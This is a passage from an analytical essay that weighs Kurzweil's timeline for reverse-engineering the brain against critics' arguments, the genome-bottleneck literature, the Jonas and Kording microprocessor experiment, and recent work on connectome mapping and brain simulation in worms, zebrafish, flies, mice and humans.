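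Novella also thought Kurzweil relied too much on repetition. He agreed that some patterns in the brain recur billions of times, but each copy has its own meaningful connections to the rest of the brain and the body. In the primary visual cortex, the neurons form a grid that corresponds to the field of view, so a simple rule covers most of the connections. Novella suggested that this is why researchers had made the most progress there. Nobody knew how a pattern of connections represents a word, or how it links the word to its spelling, pronunciation and meaning. Success with the visual cortex is therefore a poor guide to how simple other regions are.

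### What later neuroscientists made of the same numbers

Since 2010, several neuroscientists have used a version of Kurzweil's arithmetic. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that the brain's wiring diagram is far too complex for the genome to list, so the genome must contain rules for wiring instead. Zador calls this compression the "genomic bottleneck". He infers that the rules are powerful because animals can do so much with little or no learning. Spiders can hunt from birth, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When mothers of one species raise the young of another, the young still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Upbringing cannot explain this, so the genome evidently specifies more of the brain's design than Myers allowed.

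*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the information in the human wiring diagram at up to 10¹⁵ bits, at least a million times more than the genome can hold. Kurzweil's figure for an adult brain is a thousand times higher still, but both figures raise the question of how a comparatively simple genome can give rise to trillions of connections. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) use artificial neural networks to study this question in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*.

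*Constructive connectomics* proposes one way a growing brain could unpack such a compressed code. A plain list of the connections in a mouse's brain would take about ten trillion bytes, but a list that size could also describe many wirings that a growing brain could never produce. As cells divide, related cells stay near one another and have similar patterns of gene activity. This creates gradients of gene activity across the brain that growing nerve fibres can follow, so the genome does not have to store a separate address for every fibre.

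*Decoding Cortical Microcircuits* (2025) treats the genome's limited capacity as the primary evidence that compact rules guide the brain's wiring. *Lost in translation* uses similar numbers to conclude that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone. It compares the genome's six billion bits with a conservative estimate of 10¹⁴ for the brain's connections. The two conclusions are compatible, since a few shared rules can produce brains that differ a great deal. But the second makes it harder to understand the brain by mapping one person's, because some of what the map shows may be specific to that person.

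### Why a short description sets no date

Horgan rejected Kurzweil's argument for a different reason. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, he quotes Kurzweil's claim that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears" and answers that for a decade or two neuroscientists and geneticists had kept finding deeper levels of complexity, which had frustrated attempts to develop treatments. This does not refute the estimate, because a short genome can produce very complicated cells. But one of Horgan's examples undermines what Kurzweil wants to infer from it. Ten years after scientists announced the first draft of the human genome, the *New York Times* reporter Nicholas Wade wrote that geneticists were "almost back to square one" in knowing where to look for the causes of common diseases. They had nearly all of the genome's 800 million bytes and still could not explain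 much of what it does.

Novella's assessment helps to separate three quantities. The information needed to specify a brain may well be small, as Kurzweil says, if the brain can develop in a suitable environment. The complexity of the grown brain is much larger because it includes the results of chance and experience. The time needed to understand the brain depends on how hard it is to discover which details matter and how they work together, and neither of the other quantities measures that difficulty.

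Kurzweil's own book contains an example of a system that has a short description but is hard to understand. Rule 110, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram studied, applies to a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the whole rule. Yet with the right starting pattern, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, and there is no general shortcut for predicting what it will do. The length of the rule doesn't help us estimate how long it would take to work out what a particular pattern is computing.

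The length of a program also does not show how long it will take to find. Evolution needed several billion years to arrive at the human brain. Kurzweil expects people to be much faster because they can study the finished brain, but the date then depends on how quickly they learn from it. His estimate of the design's size is evidence against the claim that the design is too large for people ever to handle.

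Part of Myers's second post still holds for the same reason. He complained that Kurzweil had no measure of how much scientists knew about the brain, how much they needed to know, or how fast they were learning. The genome estimate is a count of bytes of design, which doesn't measure how much scientists need to know. Nobody knows how many of the 25 million bytes neuroscientists have already accounted for, so it's impossible to calculate how long the rest will take.

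Novella was more optimistic than Myers. In *Reverse Engineering the Brain* (2008), he thought it highly likely that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain in the 21st century. In 2010 he still expected them to succeed, and even to build an artificial brain, but he would not guess when. He said that nobody knew how complex the problem was, and that Kurzweil's goal of understanding the brain's "basic functions" was so vague that Kurzweil could declare victory at any time. Novella also doubted that the genome project was a good precedent. Its last tenth was no harder than its first, whereas in some fields, such as speech recognition, he saw each improvement becoming harder than the one before. Engineers greatly improved speech recognition over the following decade, so progress is no easier to forecast when it seems to be slowing down than when it seems to be speeding up.

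## Why more data about the brain may not bring understanding at the same rate

Forecasting when scientists will understand the brain requires estimating how fast they are learning, and the size of the genome does not help with that. Kurzweil expected understanding to keep up with the data, which were growing exponentially. Several critics disputed this between 2011 and 2013. Linden thought understanding grows by about the same amount each year. Allen and Greaves thought each advance makes the next one harder, and Christof Koch thought progress was slower still.

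### Exponential data and linear insight

Linden agrees with Kurzweil that the mind resides entirely in the nervous system, with no soul or other ingredient that a machine would lack, and that better technology will be central to understanding the brain. But he thinks Kurzweil's timetable needs "a miracle" in the 2020s, when the accumulated data would have to reveal how a brain develops, perceives, decides and becomes conscious.

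Linden's main example is the human genome. Sequencing was becoming exponentially faster and cheaper, and by 2011 biologists had also sequenced rats, mice, flies, zebrafish and rhesus monkeys. From the human genome they learned that stretches of chromosome repeat more often than they had thought, and that humans have fewer genes than they had predicted, controlled in more complex ways. He considers this useful but not revelatory, because nobody could look at the finished sequence and see what makes people uniquely human or how a fertilised egg becomes a newborn.

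Linden contrasts this with research on methylation, a chemical modification of DNA that can silence a gene by changing how the DNA interacts with surrounding proteins. This research explained a set of puzzles, but Linden says such insights came slowly, from small-scale science and not from huge data sets. He sees the same pattern in brain research. The Allen Brain Atlas, produced by Paul Allen's own institute, shows where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain. Linden calls it a wonderful tool that has led to few "Eureka!" moments.

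These examples show that a large increase in data can bring a modest increase in insight. They do not show that insight grows linearly over many years, because Linden did not count insights over time. He also wrote his essay only eight years after the genome was completed, and researchers may need longer than that to exploit a new kind of data. His own experience is better evidence. He had studied the brain for 28 years, and if the pace of discovery had doubled every decade, he would probably have noticed the roughly sevenfold rise. But he might not have noticed a single doubling over the whole period, and even that rate of growth would make a large difference over a century.

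Linden also doubts that the data will arrive on Kurzweil's schedule, because brain tissue has so little room for nanobots. He compares a nanobot, which would be seven microns (thousandths of a millimetre) across, to a Volkswagen Beetle in a multi-storey car park where large SUVs stand half an inch apart and vital cables fill the gaps. The nanobot would also need its own power source and have to evade the cells that attack foreign bodies in the brain, without disturbing what it was measuring. Linden thinks these problems are enormous but not unsolvable. Solving them would only produce more data, which would not answer his main objection.

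### The complexity brake

The complexity brake is Allen and Greaves's reason for doubting that better tools will speed up understanding. They observe that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they typically need more specialised knowledge to describe it and must extend their theories in more complicated ways. In a passage quoted at length in economist Arnold Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they contrast the brain with a computer, which has billions of identical transistors. They say that evolution and the environment have refined each of the brain's circuits individually, so researchers find more variation the closer they look. New findings also force researchers to revise what they thought they knew.

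Kling thinks the same is true of cancer and macroeconomics, where researchers made a lot of progress before the brake slowed them. One of his readers objected that the world was hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it. Another answered that Newton had revealed complexity that nobody knew was there. Both can be right. Astronomers could use Newton's laws to calculate the orbits of the planets long before physicists had a deeper theory of gravity. If neuroscientists likewise need only a theory good enough to build from, a growing list of open questions doesn't show that such a theory is far off.

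Allen and Greaves expect the complexity brake to end eventually. In an extract in The Dish's blog post *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they reason that the brain is a finite set of neurons and obeys physical laws, so the increase in complexity must end one day. Until then, they expect the pace of progress to depend on the brake and on the arrival of powerful new theories.

Allen and Greaves also think that nobody can predict when such theories will arrive. *Existential risk from AI* quotes them as saying that science advances through "unpredictable flashes of insight" between long stretches of slow laboratory work. AI Impacts lists their examples from neuroscience, which include long-term potentiation (a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons) and the arrangement of the cortex in columns. But unpredictable breakthroughs may come early as well as late, which is an equally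 good reason to distrust Kurzweil's precise dates and Allen and Greaves's claim that the singularity will be a very long time coming.

### How much harder the work has to get

The complexity brake cancels the benefit of better tools only if the work gets harder about as fast as the tools improve. Novella had made a similar point in 2010 in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*. He supposed, for illustration, that each one-percent improvement in a technology is ten times harder than the one before, and concluded that this would offset the exponential progress of the tools.

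We can measure understanding of the brain by counting insights of equal importance. If the total amount of data about the brain doubles every year, how fast understanding grows depends on how much data each new insight requires.

| Data needed for each new insight | How understanding grows |
|---|---|
| The same amount every time | It doubles every year |
| Twice the first amount for the second insight, three times for the third, and so on | It doubles about every two years |
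| Twice as much as for the previous insight | Linearly, by one insight a year |
| Ten times as much as for the previous insight, as in Novella's illustration | Linearly, by one insight about every 3.3 years |
| Twice as much as for the previous insight, then four times, then eight times | Sublinearly, with gaps of about one year, two years, three years and so on |

Linden's view corresponds to the cases where each insight takes a fixed multiple of the data needed for the one before, and Kurzweil's to the cases where the amount needed stays the same or rises slowly.

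Allen and Greaves say that the brain is getting harder to understand as scientists learn more. This may well be true, but in the second row of the table the work also gets steadily harder, and understanding still grows exponentially. To rule out exponential growth, they would have to show that the difficulty multiplies with each insight. Their examples of variation in the brain don't show this.

### Koch's ten million years

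In *Modular Biological Complexity*, an article in *Science*, Koch (2012) wrote that people who expected a full simulation of the brain within a decade had not properly assessed the complexity of living systems. Genes, proteins and cells differ greatly, and they interact over distances from nanometres to metres and over times from microseconds to years. Koch argued that a complete understanding would require probing a large fraction of these interactions, by experiment or by computer.

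The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar explains Koch's calculation in Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*. Koch used Bell numbers, which count the ways of dividing a set of different things into groups. Three things can be grouped in five ways: all together, all separate, or any one of them apart from the other two. For ten things the number is 115,975. For the two million neurons in Koch's example of the visual cortex, the number has millions of digits. Koch found that working through all the interactions would take something like ten million years, even if computers kept improving in line with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

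If Kurzweil had only underestimated the brain's computing power, exponential growth in computing would make up for the error. But the number of groupings grows faster than exponentially with the number of neurons, so computers would need tens of millions of doublings to match it.

However, researchers can understand a system without examining every possible grouping of its parts. Koch describes how engineers group the components of a circuit into modules, then study each module and the interactions between modules. Twelve separate parts, for example, allow 4,213,597 groupings. If the parts form three modules of four, there are 15 groupings within each module and five among the modules, or 50 in all. The estimate of ten million years therefore applies only to a brain with no structure that researchers can exploit. Jogalekar suspects that the brain is modular, but he expects the modules to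 be hard to define, partly because they may change from moment to moment. The Bell numbers do not measure how fast neuroscientists can find them.

In a February 2013 review of Kurzweil's book *How to Create a Mind* for *Science*, Koch agreed that computing power and data about the brain were growing exponentially, but he wrote that "our understanding increases sublinearly", meaning that each year adds less than the year before. Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year* reproduces the main passages. As evidence, he said that basic questions about cortical circuits that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel posed in 1962 remained open fifty years later. He added that brain imaging had not yet affected standard medical practice. The forthcoming edition of the main American manual of psychiatric diagnosis contained no criteria based on fMRI.

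The open questions show that progress on them was slow, but researchers can answer many new questions while old ones stay open. The manual shows how useful imaging was to doctors, who also care about cost and reliability. Koch's examples don't show that understanding was growing sublinearly, because they don't compare its pace at two different times.

He made a stronger case when he criticised Kurzweil's knowledge of anatomy. He said that Kurzweil had, among other errors, mistaken the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, for part of the cortex. Such errors are a reason to doubt Kurzweil's account of how much neuroscientists already understand.

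Koch's and Allen's views are not independent evidence. Koch was chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, and Allen's family foundation supported Koch's 2012 article. But Allen was also funding the institute's mapping of the visual cortex, and Koch had left a professorship to work there, so both evidently thought more data would help.

### Kurzweil's reply to Allen and Greaves

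Kurzweil replied in October 2011 that he had written *The Singularity Is Near* to answer objections like these, including the complaint that software was "stuck in the mud" while hardware improved. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post with long extracts from both sides, contains his main arguments.

Allen and Greaves objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law, and that such "laws" can stop working. Kurzweil answered the first objection by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict where a particular molecule will go, but the laws of thermodynamics predict very precisely how the gas as a whole will behave. He argued that individual technology projects are similarly unpredictable, but their combined results follow smooth trends. To the second objection he gave his usual answer, that when one method (such as shrinking vacuum tubes) reaches its limit,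 engineers turn to another.

A gas behaves predictably because it contains so many molecules that their individual irregularities cancel out. Computer engineering is somewhat similar, since many companies make many small improvements. But if understanding the brain depends on a few major ideas, as Allen and Greaves suggest, a long wait for one of them will not average out.

Kurzweil used his genome argument again to answer the complexity brake, this time to show that the brain's circuits cannot all be unique. Allen and Greaves could reply that circuits also differ because of experience, and they had mentioned environmental factors. But they also implied that evolution shaped every circuit separately, and the genome is too small for that.

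Kurzweil also repeated that he wanted researchers to understand the brain's parts, not just simulate them. They would have to learn how each type of neuron works and how the functional modules connect. Like Kurzweil, Koch hoped to make the problem manageable by finding the brain's modules.

### How the pace changes the date

AI Impacts found that Allen and Greaves gave too few measurements in their essay to settle the date of the singularity, and noted that people with at least as much expertise disagreed with them. It wanted comparable measures of what brain science and AI research had achieved and how fast they were progressing.

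Hanson had already asked Linden for numbers of this kind. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he deferred to Linden's knowledge of neuroscience and agreed that Kurzweil seemed too optimistic. But he argued that if Linden believed linear progress could not finish by 2040, he must have had some idea of how much work remained and how fast it was going. Hanson asked, for example, whether neuroscientists were 20 percent of the way there and advancing by 5 percent a decade. At that rate, the remaining 80 percent would take 160 years. He also asked for a separate estimate for emulation, since he thought it required only good models of individual cells. Even if emulation was a century away, he wanted people to know so that they could start to prepare.

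Hanson's figures were only an illustration, but they can also show how much depends on whether the pace changes. Suppose the next decade brings 5 percentage points in every case, and each later decade brings a fixed proportion more or less than the one before.

| Gain in each decade, compared with the previous one | Time needed for the remaining 80 percent |
|---|---|
| Twice as large | About 41 years |
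| 50 percent larger | About 54 years |
| 10 percent larger | About 100 years |
| The same | 160 years |
| 5 percent smaller | About 314 years |
| 10 percent smaller | Never (progress levels off at 70 percent) |

If the gain doubles every decade, the first four decades add 5, 10, 20 and 40 points and bring the total to 95 percent. The fifth decade would add 80 more, so the last 5 points take only about seven months. Kurzweil assumes that the rate of technical progress in general doubles every decade, which produces roughly the "20,000 years of progress" he predicted for the 21st century in a passage that The Dish quotes. Even at that pace, neuroscientists who started from Hanson's figures in 2011 would not finish until about 2052, more than 25 years after Kurzweil's date for effective models of the whole brain.

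Small differences in pace are hard to see at first, even when they determine whether the work takes a century or never finishes. After two decades, neuroscientists would have gained 10.5 points if their pace had risen by 10 percent and 9.5 points if it had fallen by 10 percent. Without a good measure of understanding, two competent observers could easily disagree about which had happened.

Linden and Kurzweil therefore disagreed about a rate that neither had measured. Linden's "linear" and Kurzweil's "exponential" describe the shape of a curve, but predicting a date also requires a starting point, a speed and an agreed endpoint.

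### A test with unlimited data

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, wrote in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (2011) that molecular biology might advance even faster than computers and greatly improve experiments on the brain. He expected the bottleneck to shift then from obtaining data to interpreting it. If interpretation takes half of a research team's time, even instant data collection can only double the team's speed. To go faster, the team would also have to speed up interpretation, perhaps with better software. An essay in Nautilus raises a similar worry about a laboratory that maps brain tissue with a 61-beam electron microscope, where the writer foresaw "big data and small comprehension".

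Kording and the computer scientist Eric Jonas later tested what neuroscientists could learn from perfect data. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers such as the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely, so the two could check whether the methods gave the right answers.

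The Visual6502 team had already removed the packaging from several of the chips, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how the chip's 3,510 transistors connect. The team had also written a simulation accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each. They could observe every transistor and wire, and the simulation generated about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

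They wanted the methods to lead towards the explanation of the chip that engineering students learn. The chip reads an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch on the necessary parts. It might then add two numbers and store the result. Circuits called adders do the addition, and they consist of simple logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

Neuroscientists often study what a part of the brain does by observing what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent with a microprocessor, disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each of three video games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of about as many others had no effect. Another 186 transistors were each necessary for only one game. These transistors belong to general-purpose circuits that some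 games happened to need while starting up, but a careless researcher might have concluded that some of them were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

The other methods gave similarly mixed results.

| Method | What it found | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Groups that store data, invert signals or control the chip's small internal stores (registers) | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not explain how it computes |
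| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels | The five examples that Jonas and Kording showed were not directly related to the pixel's brightness |
| Looking for correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs seemed almost independent, but the whole group was coordinated, as in brains | Very simple interactions had produced the pattern |
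| Averaging the activity of each region, much as fMRI does | Rhythms that differed between regions and resembled brain signals | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's (Granger causality) | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | It missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in *Pitfall* |
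| Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six signals | Signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | They revealed little about how the chip processes information |

The methods did find real structure. The experiment is troubling because many of the results looked like published findings about brains. A neuroscientist who finds similar rhythms in a brain has no circuit diagram she can use to check whether they matter.

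The experiment supports Linden better than his own examples do. Jonas and Kording had the complete and exact data that Kurzweil expects from future scanners, and still could not derive an explanation from it. The chip should also have been easier to explain than a brain. Its transistors are all of one type and behave predictably, whereas the human brain has hundreds of types of neurons, whose activity is partly random.

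But they used each method in what they call a "naïve" way, and they warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains. They studied only the start of each game, and they thought disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as an addition. A real laboratory would also use its first results to form a hypothesis, test it and try again, perhaps for decades. The experiment therefore shows that one round of these methods is not enough, even with perfect data, but not how long a determined research community would need.

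Jonas and Kording thought that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the approaches they were using. If neuroscientists had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for them. Jonas and Kording also called for methods that search for a hierarchy of parts, and for testing new methods on chips before relying on them to interpret brains. They saw some use in wiring diagrams. Visual6502's diagram had made the simulation possible, although the team already knew exactly how a transistor behaves.

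Later authors have applied the lesson to their own fields. *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020) asks whether a tinnitus researcher could understand a microprocessor, and agrees that none of the methods explained how the chip works. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) points out that AI researchers and computational neuroscientists already test new methods on standard data sets or on artificial data with known properties, the kind of check Jonas and Kording recommend.

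*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that the chip study lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs, and that more data would not have helped. If the same is true of the brain, understanding may barely improve for years while data accumulate, then improve quickly once somebody finds the right theory. In that case, even an accurate measurement of the recent pace of progress might not help much in predicting the date of the singularity.

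## What brain mapping and simulation have achieved against their schedules

In 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, said that researchers could build a simulated human brain within about ten years. Even Kurzweil thought this was too optimistic. Markram already led the Blue Brain Project, which had set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. In 2013 the European Union started the Human Brain Project, which had related goals and a planned budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade. When the project ended in 2023, its scientists had produced brain atlases and shared computing tools, but no working simulation of a human brain. Schons (2025) writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that the work advanced useful tools and data but that several of the original goals proved harder to reach than expected. Blue Brain's partial models of the rat brain reached 4.2 million neurons,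 about 2 percent of the animal's total.

In 2012 Koch warned against expecting a full simulation within a decade, and he was right. But Markram wanted to model mammals before anyone had mapped even a fruit fly's complete brain. Small animals are a better test of Kurzweil's belief that good models soon follow good data, because researchers have since collected much of the data on them.

### Maps and recordings

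To map a brain's connections, researchers preserve it after the animal has died, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. To record activity, researchers usually alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active. This method, calcium imaging, can follow many neurons at once but is often too slow to detect single spikes.

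*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews how far brain mapping and simulation have come. The table combines its figures with those in Schons's guide.

| Animal | Neurons | Connections mapped | Share of neurons recorded individually at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, in about ten animals | About 50 percent |
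| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, proofreading unfinished | About 80 percent |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain of a female, whole central nervous system of a male | About 1 percent |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2 percent of the brain | 1 to 2 percent |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | Close to zero |

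Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, the threshold Zanichelli and colleagues set for a whole brain. Researchers can record most of the fish's neurons but have not finished mapping the connections between them. They have mapped all of the fly's connections but can record only about one in a hundred of its neurons individually.

### The worm

In 1986 John White and colleagues published the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, after some fifteen years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand on printed photographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, the junctions where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next. Nearly forty years later, nobody had built a convincing computer simulation of the worm.

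OpenWorm, an open collaboration that began in 2011, combined the worm's wiring with models of its muscles, body and ion channels (the pores that carry electrical current into and out of a neuron). The simulated worm can move forward, but its neurons drive its body without receiving any feedback from it. In 2024 a Chinese team added this feedback in BAAIWorm, which models 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and moves in a realistic zigzag towards a simulated chemical. When the researchers removed the model's synapses, it moved forward less well, so the wiring contributes to its behaviour. Schons admires both projects but concludes that the digital worm "can't really crawl". BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and most of what a worm does, including learning.

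One reason is that the connectome omits some of the signals. Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others, and measured the effect for 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also influence one another with chemicals that travel outside the synapses. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, and none of the worm models that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes them. Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in as many as 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections.

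The worm model is decades behind the map, which looks like clear evidence against Kurzweil's schedule. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the delay to missing data on how the neurons behave, which the map did not include, and to the late arrival of tools for collecting it. Researchers first used light to control a worm's neurons in 2005, and for years they had trouble tracking individual neurons in an animal that constantly bends. If this is the main reason for the delay, modellers spent most of those decades waiting for data. The delay still counts against Kurzweil's schedule, because a forecaster who doesn't know which data a model needs can't tell when researchers will have enough.

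Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the worms' next brain activity, and measured how much the predictions improved with more data. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 time steps of 0.7 seconds each. The rate at which errors fell as the data grew implies that predicting 180 steps, nine times as far, would take about thirty times as much data, or roughly 8,400 worms. This is one of the few numerical estimates of the benefit of more data, though it does not measure understanding, because the networks predict activity without explaining it.

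### The zebrafish larva

A zebrafish larva is transparent, so researchers can photograph activity across nearly its whole brain through a microscope. One experiment recorded more than 70,000 neurons about once a second for two hours while the fish watched moving patterns and tried to swim. The researchers published the data as a public forecasting test called ZAPBench. The first models could predict activity a short time ahead but did worse over longer periods, and training on two other fish did not help. The recordings also miss much of the activity, because the imaging method, calcium imaging, is about a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons.

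Models of single circuits have done better. Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem of one fish, including the circuit that holds the eyes steady. They built a very simple model from the wiring, and it correctly predicted how strongly each group of neurons responds to eye position in recordings from 20 other fish. Another team's model, simZFish, keeps its place in a current by tracking how the scenery moves past, as real larvae do. A robot with the same controller also kept its place in moving water. simZFish represents groups of neurons by their average activity, so it reproduces the behaviour without copying any fish's brain.

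The connectome of the fish recorded for ZAPBench is not yet finished. In 2025 researchers expected to release it within a year or so. Modellers would then have both the wiring and the activity of nearly a whole vertebrate brain from one individual.

### The fruit fly

In October 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading it took 33 person-years. Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map for a model of more than 127,000 neurons, with very few assumptions about how each one works:

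- A neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total if nothing more arrives, and fires when the total passes a threshold.
- The number of synapses between two neurons determines how strongly one affects the other.
- The substance that a neuron is predicted to release determines whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours.
- A single number, the same for the whole brain, sets the strength of one synapse.

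Shiu's team adjusted only that last number, choosing it so that strong activity in sugar-sensing neurons would produce about 80 percent of the maximum response in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart. They then stimulated other sensory neurons in the model, or silenced neurons along the pathway, and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming the antennae, 91 percent were correct. The model also predicted that a little-understood type of taste neuron inhibits feeding, and experiments supported this.

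The result from Shiu's team is the best evidence so far that a connectome can reveal what a brain does. The model had only one adjustable number, so the team had little opportunity to tune it until it gave the right answers. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues found similar evidence in the fly's visual system. They trained a network with the fly's wiring to detect motion, and it reproduced known properties of the real neurons. This match depended heavily on having the correct connections.

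However, Shiu's team tested circuits that biologists already knew well, so the 91 percent doesn't measure how well the model would do in the rest of the brain. (Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 review.) In the model, every neuron is silent until somebody stimulates it, whereas a living brain is always active. The team left out direct electrical connections between neurons and treated dopamine and similar substances as simple excitation. The model's synapses never change strength, so it cannot learn from experience.

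In September 2026 Google Research and the Janelia research campus published a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. It covers about 166,000 neurons, of which about 33,000 are in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Researchers had previously mapped brains and nerve cords from different flies. Now they can trace a route from the eye to the leg in one animal, which should help anyone trying to connect a model brain to a body.

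### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems presented what it called an "upload" of a fly, a connectome-based brain model connected to a virtual body. Connecting the two is progress, since in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues listed the fact that brain models and body models were separate as one of the field's gaps. But the word "upload" is questionable, because an upload should preserve an individual's memories and habits. Flies have individual habits, such as a lasting preference for turning left or right, and they remember past fights and rejections. A wiring map alone doesn't record the strength of each synapse, and a model like Shiu's gives every synapse the same strength. Nobody has shown that the simulation retains anything the original fly had learned.

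Another objection is that a lifelike walk is weak evidence that the brain model is accurate, because engineers can make a virtual fly body walk convincingly with no brain model at all. The female's map covers the brain but not the nerve cord, which helps to coordinate the legs, so anyone who attaches a body to that map must control the legs some other way. Schons notes that NeuroMechFly, a widely used virtual fly body, walks and grooms with a blend of control methods inspired by biology. A stronger test of the model would be to change it, for example by silencing a neuron, and check whether its behaviour changes as a real fly's does.

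### The mouse, and models the size of a human brain

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly. The MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in one mouse's visual cortex, then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. That volume contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, though people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The work cost about $100 million. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health began an effort to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

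Simulations have become much larger than the maps. In 2020 Yazan Billeh and colleagues modelled about 52,000 neurons of the mouse's visual cortex. In 2025 American and Japanese researchers used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, roughly the size of a mouse's entire cortex. But because nobody has mapped the whole cortex, modellers have to infer most of its connections from general rules and partial data. The Fugaku simulation is good evidence that computers can simulate a network of this size, but it cannot show whether the model matches a real mouse's cortex.

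In 2024 Jianfeng Feng and his colleagues at Fudan University ran the largest model of a human brain, simulating 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of Feng's own brain and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as real neurons have. The model ran on 14,012 graphics processors and took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. When the team converted the model's activity into an artificial brain scan, the result correlated moderately with real scans of Feng.

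By neuron count, this network could be said to fulfil Markram's promise about five years late, but its guessed connections leave it far from the detailed biological model he wanted. Forecasts of "a simulated human brain" are easy to dispute afterwards unless the forecaster says in advance how the model must resemble the brain.

Kurzweil's estimates of the computing power needed for brain models have held up better than his dates for them. Schons estimates that simulating a neuron and its synapses usually takes 1 million to 10 million operations a second. For 86 billion neurons, the total is roughly 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸, which falls between Kurzweil's low estimate of 10¹⁶ and his high one of 10¹⁹. More detailed neuron models would need more. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main hardware limits for mammal-sized models are now memory and the speed of data transfer between chips, rather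 than raw processing power.

### How fast recording has improved

Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the number of neurons that researchers record at once by the number of useful measurements per neuron per second, which they cap at 200. By this measure, recording improved about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025, doubling about every 2.6 years. Kurzweil had reported that the resolution of scanners outside the skull was doubling every year. At that rate, recording would have improved about 130,000-fold over the same period.

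The comparison isn't exact, because Kurzweil was describing a different kind of instrument. But he needed detailed data from living human brains, and the recent gains came mostly from altering animals' genes or opening their skulls. In people, surgeons can implant electrodes that record from hundreds of neurons, or perhaps a thousand. Functional MRI covers the whole brain, but a typical measurement averages over tens of thousands of neurons.

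If recording continues to improve at the measured rate, researchers might record a whole mouse brain in the late 2050s. That would mean measuring 70 million neurons 200 times a second, for a total of 14 billion measurements a second. One of the largest recordings so far followed about a million neurons twice a second, which is 7,000 times fewer measurements. Closing that gap would take about 13 doublings, or 33 years. Schons is less hopeful and thinks a whole-brain recording may not happen until late this century, if at all. Zanichelli and colleagues say that such recordings face severe physical constraints. If they are right, the exponential trend will break before researchers can record the whole brain.

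The field's small size may explain some of the delay. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and that the total including related fields is probably below 5,000. More money could speed up the work, but it might not change the physical limits.

### Inferring activity from wiring

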